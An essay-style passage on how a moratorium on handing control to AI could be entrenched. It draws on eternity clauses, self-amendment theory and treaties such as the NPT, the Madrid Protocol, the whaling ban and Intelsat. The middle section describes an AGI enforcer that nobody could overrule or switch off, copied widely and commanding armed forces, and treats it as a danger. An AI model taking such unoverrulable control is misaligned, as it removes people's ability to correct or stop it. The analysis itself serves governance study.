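Lawmakers can still change a rule that takes 67 votes to amend, so drafters who want more certainty can write an eternity clause, which no vote can change. In theory, an eternity clause in a moratorium on AI succession would remove the risk of hasty succession, and would also make human rule permanent, whatever people learned about the successors. Past eternity clauses have been much weaker than they looked, but AI may soon make them stronger.

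### From a higher bar to an eternity clause

Drafters can entrench a rule to very different degrees.

| Degree of entrenchment | What it takes to change the rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | An ordinary majority | Utah's law against AI personhood |
| Ordinary constitutional protection | Two thirds of both houses | Most of the German Basic Law |
| Extra protection | The usual majorities, plus the consent of whoever would lose | Each American state's equal vote in the Senate |
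| Absolute, until a date | Nothing is enough before that date | The US slave trade clause, until 1808 |
| Absolute, with no end date | Nothing is enough | Article 79(3) of the Basic Law |

Article 79(3) of Germany's constitution makes some amendments "inadmissible" (Constitute Project, *Germany 1949 (rev. 2014)*, English text). No majority may pass an amendment affecting the division of the country into states, the states' part in making laws, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20. Those two articles protect human dignity and make Germany a democratic and social federal state. The drafters had watched the Weimar Republic collapse and wanted to stop a later majority from abolishing democracy.

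Article 20 also says that all state authority comes from the people, which is hard to reconcile with giving final control to AI. So Germany may have had an eternity clause against AI succession since 1949. But under Article 146, the Basic Law, including that clause, ceases to apply once a new constitution freely adopted by the German people takes effect.

The US Constitution shows that entrenchment can have an end date. Article I stopped Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808, and Article V barred amendments to that clause until the same year. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Prohibition on Amendment*, John Rutledge of South Carolina demanded this protection because he would not let states without slaves change the rules on slavery. Congress passed a ban in March 1807, by 113 votes to 5 in the House and 18 to 9 in the Senate. It took effect on 1 January 1808,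 the first day the Constitution allowed. The Heritage Foundation adds that slaveholders no longer depended on imports by then.

The slave trade didn't become illegal automatically when its constitutional protection expired in 1808, because Congress still had to pass a law. An ordinary sunset clause ends a rule on a set date, but when an entrenchment expires, the rule it protected stays in force and becomes open to change. A moratorium designed this way might be unamendable for ten years and then continue until a vote lifted it. That would avoid the accidental lapse that makes sunset clauses dangerous here, and if good successors appeared early, the entrenchment would delay them by at most ten years. Constitutions that temporarily shield new provisions usually do so for five to ten years.

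The delay can still harm people who had no part in the bargain. Traders brought tens of thousands of captives into the United States during the protected years. If digital minds can suffer, they could be in a similar position under a moratorium that nobody may amend.

A temporary shield should also block only changes that weaken the ban. If it blocked every amendment, nobody could close a loophole that companies found in the first year. Someone would then have to judge which changes weaken the ban, and some cases won't be obvious, such as an amendment that classed uploaded people as humans.

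### Can an amendment rule abolish itself?

The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross thought that no amendment rule could lawfully change itself. The philosopher Peter Suber, in *Self-Application*, sets out the argument, which runs as follows for a moratorium that takes 67 votes to change:

1. A change to the moratorium is valid if, and only if, 67 members vote for it.
2. 67 members have voted for a new rule on changes.
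3. So the new rule is valid, and it provides that a change is valid if, and only if, 51 members vote for it.

The conclusion contradicts the first step. Ross would say this is a problem even if the two rules apply at different times, because the new rule gets all its authority from the old one, so both must hold together for the argument to work, and an argument whose conclusion contradicts its own premise proves nothing. To avoid the contradiction, he supposed an unwritten, unchangeable rule above every constitution. Under that rule, people must obey the existing authority until it names a successor, and then obey the successor.

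Suber, in *The Inference and Acceptance Models of Legal Change*, sees no reason to think that any legal system contains such a rule, and its convenience for logicians doesn't make it law. Ross's picture would also leave no valid law at all, because if every valid law had to follow from an earlier valid law, the chain would have no beginning. Suber instead builds on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart and holds that law ultimately rests on what officials and the public accept, which includes self-amendment. Suber counts 47 American states that have changed their own amendment clauses, and no court has ever struck down such a change.

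Legislators can try to get round an eternity clause by first repealing the clause itself. Germany's Article 79(3) doesn't list itself among the provisions it protects. Read literally, it would let two thirds of both houses repeal Article 79(3) and then abolish democracy. The American guarantee of equal votes in the Senate has the same gap, and Suber's *Paradox of Self-Amendment* uses it as the typical example of a clause that protects only other clauses. German jurists mostly hold that Article 79(3) protects itself by implication, since it would otherwise be pointless. Portugal's 1976 constitution put collective ownership of the main means of production beyond amendment, but in 1989 legislators deleted that protection and opened the way to privatisation.

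Drafters of a moratorium should therefore list the protecting clause among the things it protects. But even good wording can fail. The New Mexico constitution of 1911 allows only a convention to change its main rule on amendments. Suber's *Entrenchment, Self-Entrenchment, and Disentrenchment of the Amendment Clause Itself* describes how an ordinary amendment in 1964 seemed to change that rule anyway, by leaving constitutional amendments off the list of the legislature's business for even-numbered years. Two attorneys general disagreed about whether it had changed anything, though both concluded that legislators could propose amendments only in odd-numbered years. Legislators still proposed eight in 1970, and the attorney general then in office doubted that a court would strike them down if the voters approved.

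Hart's distinction between continuing and self-embracing power also suggests a way of thinking about succession. A legislature with continuing power can make any law except one that limits its own future power. A legislature with self-embracing power can make any law, including one that ends its own power. Suber compares the second legislature to Shakespeare's Richard II, who thinks that nobody can depose him but that he can give away his crown.

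A handover to AI would give away final control, and later voters couldn't take it back. If the people's power is continuing, no electorate may permanently limit it, so none may hand over final control or forbid a handover forever. If the power is self-embracing, an electorate may do either. Supporters of an eternity clause against succession need a mixture of the two, in which today's voters may bind their descendants but their descendants may not give up power. Someone could defend that mixture by arguing that a ban takes less from later voters than a handover would, but that argument doesn't follow from the logic of self-amendment.

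### May one generation bind the next?

Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) made Ulysses the standard example of precommitment, which means restricting your own later choices because you expect to choose badly. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. On this view, a constitution lets a people protect itself from predictable moments of panic or temptation.

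Stephen Holmes argued in 1988 that binding rules can also enable people to act, much as the rules of grammar let them say things they otherwise couldn't. A generation that inherits working procedures for elections and debate can spend its time on other questions. Holmes was partly answering Jefferson's complaint that the dead have no right to rule the living.

Jeremy Waldron rejects the comparison with Ulysses in *Law and Disagreement* (1999). Ulysses knew that he would lose his judgement when he heard the song, whereas voters who want to change their constitution may simply disagree with the people who wrote it, often for good reasons. Waldron imagines a woman who, in a period of religious certainty, gives a friend the key to her theological library and asks her never to return it. Months later she has new doubts and wants the key back. If the friend refuses, she is taking sides in an argument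 the woman is still having with herself, rather than saving her from weakness. Elster later accepted much of this criticism, and in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) stressed that constitution-makers often want to bind other people.

The story of Ulysses fits AI succession better than it fits most constitutional questions. The Sirens were dangerous because they were persuasive, and advanced AI may be dangerous for the same reason. People who had relied on AI advice for decades might come to want a handover for reasons unrelated to its merits, and people today can foresee this.

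An eternity clause, which would put part of the ban beyond amendment, would have no end point, whereas Ulysses' crew untied him once the ship had passed the Sirens' island. Ulysses also knew what the Sirens did to sailors, but nobody yet knows whether future AI systems will manipulate people or advise them well. If the advice is good, an eternity clause would still prevent people from using what they learned from it to amend that part of the ban, as if they had been manipulated.

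So Waldron's objection is a strong argument against entrenching an answer to the question of succession, but a much weaker one against entrenching the means of answering it, such as free debate and regular votes. Holmes's argument best supports entrenching those means. Like Jefferson's principle, Waldron's objection is an even stronger argument against succession itself.

### Do hard amendment rules prevent change?

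In 1994, the political scientist Donald Lutz scored the amendment rules of about 30 countries by difficulty. On average, countries with harder rules amended their constitutions less often, but there were large exceptions.

| Country | Lutz's difficulty score | Amendments per year |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.10 | 0.13 |
| Switzerland | 4.75 | 0.78 |
| Australia | 4.65 | 0.09 |
| Japan | 3.10 | 0 |

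The Swiss and Australian constitutions are about equally hard to amend, yet the Swiss amended theirs more than eight times as often. Japan had easier amendment rules than either country but had never used them.

Tom Ginsburg and James Melton argue that such differences reflect "amendment culture", a country's shared attitudes to changing its constitution. In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), they find that culture predicts constitutional change better than the amendment rule. They measure culture by how often a country amended its previous constitution, as *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* explains.

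On that measure the United States has no culture of amendment, since Americans never amended their first constitution, the Articles of Confederation. They did try, but amendments needed the consent of all thirteen states. GPO's *Article V* (2022), a chapter of the US government's annotated Constitution, quotes Charles Pinckney's complaint in 1787 that proposals had failed with eleven or twelve states in favour. So the measure partly reflects that old rule, not just culture. Other results are disputed too. According to *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability*, researchers don't agree on which methods to use, and so don't agree on whose findings are valid.

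The history of the Articles of Confederation is more useful to drafters than any of the scores. When the American states couldn't amend the Articles, they replaced them with a constitution that took effect once nine states had ratified it. MIRI's first draft treaty lets any one member block an amendment, so members who wanted a modest exemption and couldn't get it might similarly abandon the whole treaty.

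Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found a similar pattern worldwide in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009). Half of all national constitutions since 1789 lasted no more than 19 years, the term Jefferson proposed for them, and those that were easier to amend tended to last longer. If the risk of replacement stayed the same every year, a typical constitution would have about a 3 per cent chance of lasting a century, and an eternity clause normally lapses when its constitution is replaced.

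Strict amendment rules also limit the size of the changes that pass. Suppose 100 legislators hold views spread evenly from 0, a total ban, to 100, a full handover, and each votes for a proposal only if it is closer to their own view than the total ban is. A two-thirds rule then allows a move as far as about 67, a three-quarters rule allows a move to 50, and a nine-tenths rule allows a move only to 20, which might mean a few limited trials. Small reversible steps are a good way to learn, but a strict rule would also channel all the pressure for change into small exemptions, which can add up to a gradual loss of control.

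### What changes when AI enforces the rule

Eternity clauses have failed because people did not uphold them. The French parliament declared in 1884 that nobody could propose to abolish the republic by amendment, but in 1940, after Germany had defeated France, it gave full powers to Marshal Pétain, who abolished the republic in practice. Honduras put its one-term limit for presidents beyond amendment, but its supreme court refused to apply the limit in 2015. New Mexico's officials got around their state's clause in a confused way.

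In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill draws on *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, to explain how AI could close all these routes. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do the work of human officials, soldiers and judges. A dominant government could train an AGI to understand a constitution and give it the goal of enforcing that constitution. The government could then make every military and police system obey the AGI, and store copies of it in many places so that no single attack could destroy them all. If the enforcers' goals seemed to drift as they learned, officials could reload the original AGI and compare them with it. MacAskill likens this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant.

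Revolutionaries would face an army that could not change sides, and judges could not reinterpret the text while its original interpreter was still available. MacAskill thinks a constitution like this could operate indefinitely. Two countries could bind themselves to a treaty in the same way if each could verify the other's systems. This requires much better alignment methods than anyone has now, but a society ready to consider succession would probably have them.

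Using such a system to enforce a moratorium on succession would defeat the moratorium's purpose. If the system could stop anyone from ever lifting the ban, an AI that nobody could overrule would control the most important decision about civilisation's future. Even if the AI had authority over only this decision, it would differ from a constitutional court, which also has limited authority but relies on other people to carry out its rulings. The AI would need command of the armed forces and wide powers of surveillance, and it would decide for itself what counted as succession. The moratorium should treat giving an AI this power as a forbidden handover. If humans could still switch the AI off, however, they could still lift the ban, and the enforcement wouldn't be permanent.

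*Treaty-Following AI* proposes a milder safeguard, in which states would build AI agents that generally obey their instructions but refuse actions that would breach a particular treaty. If a government ordered its agents to draft a law giving an AI final command of the army, they would refuse. The government could still have human officials draft the law, so the agents would not hold final control. Because the refusal is built in, other states might need less intrusive inspections to trust that a rival was complying. The proposal covers only agents that states deploy, so it would not restrain companies.

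Under a moratorium, AI agents should follow the treaty as lawfully amended, and several states should have to confirm each new version. If the agents follow the treaty as first signed, they will keep refusing to do what it banned even after its members have lawfully amended it, and the first version will become permanent wherever governments can't work without AI. If they follow whatever text their operators load, a government can change the ban by replacing a file. The article also suggests that special tribunals could settle questions of interpretation. Human judges should sit on them, because otherwise AI systems would decide whether a proposed transfer of power to AI was legal.

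Agents like these would fit Ross's account of how law works better than Suber's. Human officials can quietly accept a defective amendment that everybody wants, as the attorney general did in New Mexico, but an agent that checked every change against the written procedure would refuse it. That would protect the ban from a government that ignored the rules, but it would also make drafting mistakes far more serious.

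Some permanent commitments could be worth making while the outcome is still uncertain. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives the example of the United States and China, each with an even chance of dominating the future. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. If each country values every tenfold increase equally, it would value the gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units, while an equal split would give it 5,000. Once one side knows it will win, it has no reason to share. Supporters and opponents of succession might also find it easiest to agree on a bargain, such as guaranteed territory for humans if a handover ever happens, before anyone knows which side will prevail.

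The essay suggests expiry dates, renegotiation in stages and a right to cancel bad deals as safeguards. In one version, the parties would agree that their deal is void if a future AI model judges that it was poorly conceived. That might work for a dispute about resources, but in a moratorium it would let an AI decide whether the ban on AI rule was a mistake.

### Three possible targets

An eternity clause for the ban itself would remove every lawful way to end it. In the first section's toy calculation, a ban that nobody can ever lift had a value of 0. A ban that people can lift does better as long as *q*, the chance that it ends if the successors are good, is more than two thirds of *r*, the chance that it ends if they are bad. Almost any serious review would meet that condition. If the loss from bad successors is 1,000 instead of 100, *q* has to be nearly seven times *r*. There is a coherent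 reason to want an eternity clause if one thinks no human institution could tell good successors from bad that reliably.

Supporters of an unamendable ban probably couldn't get what they want, though. Perfect enforcement would require an AI that no one could overrule. A written eternity clause would stop people from amending or repealing the ban after careful thought, but the ban could still end through revolution, conquest or neglect. Like an accidental lapse, those endings would have little to do with evidence about the successors.

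Entrenching the duty to review the ban is much safer. It lowers the risk of a permanent human-favouring default, because no legislature could lawfully stop the reviews, and it adds little to the risk of hasty succession, because a review doesn't itself end the ban. It also largely escapes Waldron's objection, since it requires later generations to discuss the ban without dictating what they conclude. Legislators could still ignore the duty, as Oklahoma's have ignored theirs. To have much effect, the clause would have to protect what a review depends on, including research funding and the freedom to argue for either side.

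A bar on irreversible outcomes in either direction is the most attractive of the three in principle. It would forbid both AI succession and making human rule permanent. This would rule out an AI-enforced ban, along with some less obvious steps. MacAskill points out that people may soon be able to design the preferences of AI systems and perhaps of their own children, so a government could create citizens who would never want to reconsider. The first groups to settle other star systems might also be able to hold them forever if defence is much easier than attack. Either step could settle who rules the future, even if the moratorium's text stayed the same and its reviews took place on time.

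Deciding what counts as irreversible is difficult. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define lock-in as a sharp fall in uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out. MacAskill accepts that no clear line separates lock-in from the ordinary influence of the past. The definition suits researchers but would make a poor legal test, because it would also cover a society that had learned beyond doubt that AI rule would be terrible and had freely decided against it. Drafters would do better to list forbidden acts, such as building an enforcer that nobody can switch off or designing citizens who can't change their minds, and let a court add close equivalents.

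The bar on irreversible outcomes can't be an eternity clause either, because succession is irreversible. A permanent bar would ban succession forever and so make human rule permanent, which is one of the outcomes it forbids. The bar could instead forbid irreversible steps unless people approve them through the full procedure for lifting the moratorium, with the same majorities and delay. A government that wanted to make human rule permanent would then have to argue for it openly and win as large a majority as a government that wanted to end it.

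## How have treaties that combined these devices fared?

A handover to AI in one country could endanger all the others, so a moratorium on AI succession would probably have to be a treaty. Treaty drafters have long combined end dates, reviews and voting thresholds. But a government that dislikes a treaty and can't change it can often leave, which is a problem national lawmakers mostly avoid.

### Why so many treaties have end dates

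End dates are common in international agreements. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos, 2019) reports that more than half of a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations' register had a limited term. The share was just over half for environmental agreements and above 80 per cent for economic ones, according to *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of Koremenos's book on the sample. A later chapter, *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (2016), reports that 70 per cent of the agreements let members withdraw and 19 per cent let them set aside some obligations in special circumstances. Only 13 agreements, about 6 per cent, had no end date, withdrawal clause or escape clause.

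Koremenos argues that when governments can't predict how a treaty's costs and benefits will be distributed, they may refuse a permanent deal but accept the same deal for a few years. In 1962, coffee exporters needed to agree on quotas. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers expected to grow. A limited term let both sides sign. Governments changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 to 30.8 per cent. Cooperation continued through successive agreements for about 25 years.

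In Koremenos's earlier model, in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, short terms are useful because governments learn how an agreement is working, but they learn less when results vary for unrelated reasons. This problem would be severe for a moratorium on succession, because ten years without a disaster could mean that the ban had prevented one or that there had never been much danger.

Koremenos (2009), in *The Continent of International Law*, reports that limited terms are more common where uncertainty is high and governments dislike risk, and less common where renegotiation is costly. This is good evidence of what governments choose, but not of what would be wise here. If coffee talks had failed, exporters could have resumed them the following year. The argument supports limited terms for the parts of a moratorium that divide costs and benefits, such as who pays for inspections, much more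 than for the ban itself.

### A 25-year term that became permanent

The negotiators of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) argued about this kind of uncertainty. The American and Soviet drafts of the 1960s had no end date. According to Onderco's *Networked Nonproliferation*, America's European allies objected because they feared for their security and nuclear industries. An Italian delegate warned against putting future generations in "an iron corset", which might burst. Italy proposed terms that would renew automatically, with a chance to leave at each renewal, and Germany wanted a term of five to ten years. The Soviet Union rejected easy exits. The negotiators settled on 25 years, possibly because the nuclear age was barely that old.

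Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty required a conference 25 years after the treaty took effect. There, a majority of all members would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for "an additional fixed period or periods", but they could not choose to end it. Some people thought the treaty would expire in 1995 if no majority formed. Thomas Graham, general counsel of the US government's arms control agency, argued that it would continue until members agreed on something. If he was right, the 25-year term required members to make a decision and kept the treaty in force until they did, so it was never a sunset clause. A cautious drafter would want something close to this for a moratorium.

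By 1995 the European allies no longer objected to a permanent treaty. The main opposition came from the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, many of which thought the nuclear powers had done too little to disarm. Onderco lists three alternatives to indefinite extension. Under a "green-light" rolling extension, each new term would begin only if a majority voted for it, while under a "red-light" one it would begin unless a majority voted against it. A conditional extension would have depended on progress towards disarmament, though Graham argued that the conference had no power to add conditions.

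On 11 May 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely without taking a vote. They explained in their decision, which America's Best History reprints, that "a majority exists" in favour. Opponents couldn't stop the extension, but they negotiated a set of disarmament principles and a stronger review process to accompany it. Members had previously held a review conference every five years only if a majority asked for one. From then on the conferences would be regular, with preparatory meetings in the years between. NTI notes that members would also use the conferences to set an agenda for the future as well as to examine the past.

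The extension in this bargain was immediate and permanent, while the promises made in return depended on what the nuclear powers did later. Under rolling 25-year terms, dissatisfied members could have threatened to withhold their votes in 2020, but under the indefinite extension they could only complain at a review conference that had no power over the treaty's duration.

The conferences have since gone badly. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, reports that the 2026 conference deadlocked over Iran, and that the 2015 and 2022 conferences also each failed over a single regional dispute. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, says in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* that the repeated failure to reach consensus is a setback for the process that members had strengthened in return for the extension. Six months after the 2026 conference, Khotcholava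 (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still found divisions over the treaty's three main subjects: disarmament, non-proliferation and the peaceful use of nuclear energy.

The lost leverage explains only part of this. The review conferences of 1980 and 1990 also ended without an agreed declaration, although the vote on extension was still to come. The conferences worked by consensus, so any one government could block a declaration. Still, the threat to vote against extension, which members could make only once in 25 years, was strongest just before the vote, and they gave it up at their first opportunity.

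The NPT is a mild example of a default becoming permanent. Its members chose permanence openly, and the treaty has probably helped keep the number of nuclear states low. But a simple majority could make the treaty permanent, while an amendment to restore fixed terms would need a majority that included every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty. The ease of that choice is worrying for a moratorium, whose first renewal conference could easily do the same because the public strongly dislikes the idea of handing control to AI. Drafters could prevent this by allowing only fixed-term extensions, so that each conference had to leave the question open for the next.

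### A ban that can end only if something replaces it

The Madrid Protocol of 1991 bans mining in Antarctica, except for scientific research. Tracey explains in *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection* that the ban has no end date. People often think it expires in 2048, but that is only when members gain another way to change it, 50 years after the Protocol took effect.

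Article 25 of the Protocol, reproduced on the Japanese government page *The Antarctic Treaty*, contains the relevant rules. It gives special rights to the Consultative Parties, the states with a vote on Antarctic affairs. There were 26 of them when members adopted the Protocol.

| Step | At any time | At a review conference, from 2048 |
|---|---|---|
| Calling a conference | Not needed | Any Consultative Party can demand one |
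| Adopting a change | All Consultative Parties agree | A majority of all members, including three quarters of the original 26 |
| Bringing it into force | All Consultative Parties ratify | Three quarters of current Consultative Parties ratify, including all of the original 26 |
| Extra condition for mining | A binding legal regime for mining is in force | The same, and the proposal itself must include the regime |
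| If an adopted change is not in force after three years | No right to leave under Article 25 | Any member can give two years' notice and leave |

The later rule is much harder to meet than the three-quarters figure makes it look. Twenty of the original 26 could adopt a change at a review conference, but it would take effect only if all 26 ratified it. Each of the 26 will therefore keep its veto after 2048, and only states that became Consultative Parties later will lose theirs.

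The right to leave changes this considerably. Suppose a conference in 2050 votes to allow mining and one of the original 26 refuses to ratify. Any member could then give notice from 2053 and be free of the Protocol from 2055. The holdout would have to choose between regulated mining and mining by former members with no agreed rules. So the vote to adopt a change may matter more than its ratification.

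If drafters copied this arrangement for a moratorium on succession, a seemingly absolute veto would last only five years after the vote, and then any single member could leave and hand over control to AI. Drafters should leave out the exit if they want a veto, or openly write in a three-quarters threshold if they are content with one.

The condition about a mining regime is a better model. Mining stays illegal until members have a binding way to decide "whether, and, if so, under which conditions" it would be acceptable. A moratorium could likewise continue until a treaty is in force that sets out how to judge possible successors and what humans would keep after a handover. This would prevent the ban from ending before the rules were settled, which is the danger when a ban simply lapses.

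But people who want the ban to last forever could refuse to negotiate the replacement, and Article 25 doesn't oblige anyone to draft one. Antarctic history suggests how hard it can be to agree on such rules. In 1988, after six years of talks, governments finished an agreement that would have allowed mining under strict controls. It needed the consent of every state with a territorial claim, and Australia and France refused. In 1991 the same group of governments adopted the ban.

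Nobody has yet tried to lift the ban on Antarctic mining. That is weak evidence that the treaty's design works, because mining under the ice would be extremely expensive and few companies have wanted to do it. A ban on AI succession would face much stronger pressure from the start.

### A review that changed nothing

Whaling companies wanted to go on hunting when the International Whaling Commission banned commercial whaling in 1982. The ban set all commercial catch limits at zero, starting with the 1985/86 season. The clause, quoted in California Coastal Commission (2010), keeps the limits under review "based upon the best scientific advice". It required the Whaling Commission to assess the effects on whale stocks and consider setting other limits by 1990 at the latest.

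Changing a catch limit requires the support of three quarters of the members who vote for or against the change. The ban passed by 25 votes to 7, so it would have failed if two of its supporters had changed sides. Until that vote, hunting was the default, and a little over a quarter of the voters could have prevented a ban. The ban then became the default, so the same share could prevent its end.

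The Commission's scientists assessed several stocks and developed a cautious method for calculating how many whales people could kill without endangering the stocks. The Commission endorsed the method in 1994 but has never used it to set a commercial limit. Members couldn't agree on inspections, and many had come to oppose commercial whaling regardless of how many whales there were. In 2018, Japan proposed allowing some commercial whaling again. The proposal needed 51 of the 68 votes cast but received only 27.

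The clause makes the ban depend on whether whale stocks have recovered, which evidence could settle. But governments that think it wrong to kill whales for profit don't see a recovered stock as a reason to resume whaling. They are entitled to that view, and in 2018 they had a majority. They never had to replace the scientific test with a moral one and defend it, because the zero catch limits stayed in force anyway. The same could happen with a moratorium on AI succession if its text made lifting the ban depend only on whether AI systems were safe, while many of its supporters objected to rule by any AI, however safe. Reviewers would then be assessing safety even though their findings no longer decided the vote.

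Governments that wanted to hunt whales found ways to avoid the Commission's limits. A member that objects to a new limit before the deadline isn't bound by it. The Commission's catch tables, printed in the Dutch treaty gazette Tractatenblad (1995), include a note that the zero limits do not bind certain governments. Norway, which had objected, resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Iceland left the Commission in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a reservation to the ban. Japan left on 30 June 2019 and began commercial whaling in its own waters the next day.

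The whaling ban therefore illustrates both failures. It became a default that no realistic vote could change for most members, and it ended for a few without the members collectively deciding that the evidence was good enough. It still protects many whales, because a hunt off the Japanese coast doesn't remove protection from whales elsewhere.

### Why Intelsat moved on

Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites, is the best example of a provisional arrangement that was later replaced. It began in 1964 under interim agreements that favoured the United States, which held about 60 per cent of the votes and whose company COMSAT managed the system. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), those terms were agreed quickly in exchange for a promise to renegotiate them. MacAskill adds in Forethought's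 newsletter that the temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join.

Intelsat's interim agreement, printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), set an unusually specific timetable for its own replacement. Article IX required the governing committee to recommend permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, in a report representing "all shades of opinion". The US government then had three months to call a conference, and members were to aim for new terms by 1 January 1970. Under Article XV, the old terms would stay in force until new ones replaced them, so a delay could not leave the satellites without an owner.

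The committee reported in December 1968, and the conference opened on time the following February. But delegates needed two more years and a compromise from Japan and Australia to agree on a text. The new terms took effect in February 1973, three years after the target. They capped the American share of the votes at 40 per cent, ended COMSAT's management after a transition, and included a procedure for setting up separate regional systems.

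Several features of the arrangement probably helped. Article IX gave named bodies specific tasks with dates, whereas the whaling clause called only for the Commission to "consider" a change. Delegates settled the last disputes over the text by a two-thirds vote. The new agreement then needed ratification by two thirds of the interim members, together holding at least two thirds of the voting shares. The United States, with more than half of the shares, was the only member that could have blocked it alone. The interim agreement also promised to protect members' existing investments, so members that lost influence kept the money they had put in.

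The members' interests mattered at least as much as the drafting. They all wanted satellites, and the United States needed other countries to build ground stations or allow them, so it could not keep benefiting from the interim terms for long if its partners lost patience. Membership also grew from 11 countries in 1964 to more than 80 by 1973, according to SNAC's *International Telecommunications Satellite Consortium*, and the new members had good reason to want more say. Whaling states and their opponents had no comparable shared project to lose.

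Under Article XV, the United States kept its majority while the old terms stayed in force, so it benefited from each year of delay. This weakness did little harm in this case. During a moratorium on succession, humans would also benefit from delay, and the AI systems waiting for a decision might have no way to press for one, or at least none that humans would welcome. A delay of three years would hardly matter, but the same rule could allow a delay of three hundred.

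A timetable like Intelsat's would still fill the main gap in the Madrid Protocol. A moratorium could stay in force until a replacement was ready, and require a named body to draft one by a fixed date. Members could reject the draft, but they would at least have a definite proposal to vote on. The timetable wouldn't give them the common interest in agreeing that Intelsat's members had in satellites. Intelsat's members were also deciding how to share a service, while members of a moratorium would be deciding whether to take a step that nobody could reverse.

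### Amendment by exit

A member that can't win the vote to change a treaty may be able to get the same result for itself by withdrawing. Japan needed 51 votes to resume whaling as a member of the International Whaling Commission, but could resume without a vote once it left. An easy withdrawal clause therefore lets any government that wants to go ahead alone avoid the threshold for lifting a ban, however high that threshold is.

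Most treaties can survive a member's withdrawal. North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, but nearly every other member still has no nuclear weapons, and the treaty is still useful to them. A ban on advanced AI is different. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) argues that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten people everywhere. A handover to AI in one large state could also threaten everyone, if the AI systems then used that state's army and industry against other countries.

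The moratorium would hold only as long as every state capable of a handover stayed in it, so even a small yearly chance of each one leaving becomes serious over time. Suppose there are ten such states, and each independently has a 1 in 200 chance of leaving in any year. The chance that all ten are still members after 50 years is 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 8 per cent. Real departures wouldn't be independent, since one might provoke others or frighten them into staying.

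Scher argues that a nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage but a misaligned superintelligence would kill its owner too, so a government that understood this would not want to leave an AI treaty. This may restrain governments that fear AI, but it wouldn't restrain one that believed its own AI successors were good, and it is most important for a moratorium on succession to restrain that kind of government.

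Drafters can slow withdrawal. The Paris climate agreement barred members from giving notice of withdrawal during its first three years and required them to wait a year after giving it. As Huikuri (2023) recounts, Donald Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but it could not do so until 4 November 2020, the day after he lost an election. His successor rejoined, and the country was out for only 107 days. The delay put an election between the decision and its effect, much as Sweden requires two votes with an election between them for constitutional changes. It did not do so the second time, because the three-year bar had expired when Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and the United States was out a year later.

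A long notice period could be dangerous in a moratorium because, like a known expiry date, it would give a government time to prepare a handover. Inspections would have to continue throughout the notice period, and preferably afterwards. Some treaties bind former members. The Energy Charter Treaty, for instance, protects existing foreign investments for 20 years after a country leaves. MIRI's draft treaties go further, and would still bar a state that left from building superintelligence.

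Drafters could also omit the withdrawal clause. Under the general law of treaties, members are then presumed to have no right to leave. But it would be difficult to get governments to sign such a treaty. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that a state which expects to become more powerful gives up more by joining a treaty that is hard to leave, because it could otherwise use its growing strength to demand better terms. The countries leading in AI would expect to become more powerful. Their membership also matters most, and a capable state that never joins is as dangerous as one that leaves.

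The possibility of exit gives some protection against a permanent default that favours humans. If members kept the ban out of habit long after the evidence had changed, a credible threat to leave might force them to reconsider it. But the most credible threats would come from the governments with the most computing power, which may not have the best evidence about the successors.

Amendment rules therefore matter more when a treaty bars withdrawal. Members that can neither leave a treaty nor amend it may abandon it together, as the American states did with the Articles of Confederation. A moratorium that barred withdrawal would need an amendment threshold that a large majority could reach over time.

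## Who should vote on lifting the ban?

All the thresholds discussed so far count the votes of humans, or of governments that humans run. In Buchanan and Tullock's model, a higher threshold protects more of the voters. But if only humans vote on ending a moratorium on AI succession, even a unanimity rule does not protect digital minds that the decision might harm or prevent from ever existing.

### Everyone affected

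A democracy cannot choose its first electorate by a vote, because someone would first have to decide who could take part. Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, looks for a principle that could settle beforehand who gets a vote. Giving a vote only to the people a law binds would leave out many people it hurts. A country's fishing quota, for example, binds only its own fishermen but affects foreign ones too. He argues that, ideally, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it.

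The all-affected principle is circular if it covers only the people whom a decision actually affects, since nobody knows who they are until the electorate has decided. Goodin therefore includes anyone whom any possible outcome could affect. This would mean "giving virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere". Because that is impossible, he falls back on international law that would compensate outsiders. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, a critique, accepts that his expansive version is the only coherent one, but objects that it can no longer set the boundaries of the electorate, which was its original purpose.

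A vote on succession avoids this difficulty for humans, because a handover would affect everybody on Earth. The difficulty remains for the AIs, because the result of the vote could justify whichever electorate produced it. Suppose the successors would exist only if the ban ended. If humans vote alone and keep the ban, no successor ever exists, so the vote excluded nobody it affected. If someone votes on the successors' behalf and the ban ends, the successors do exist, so it was right to include them.

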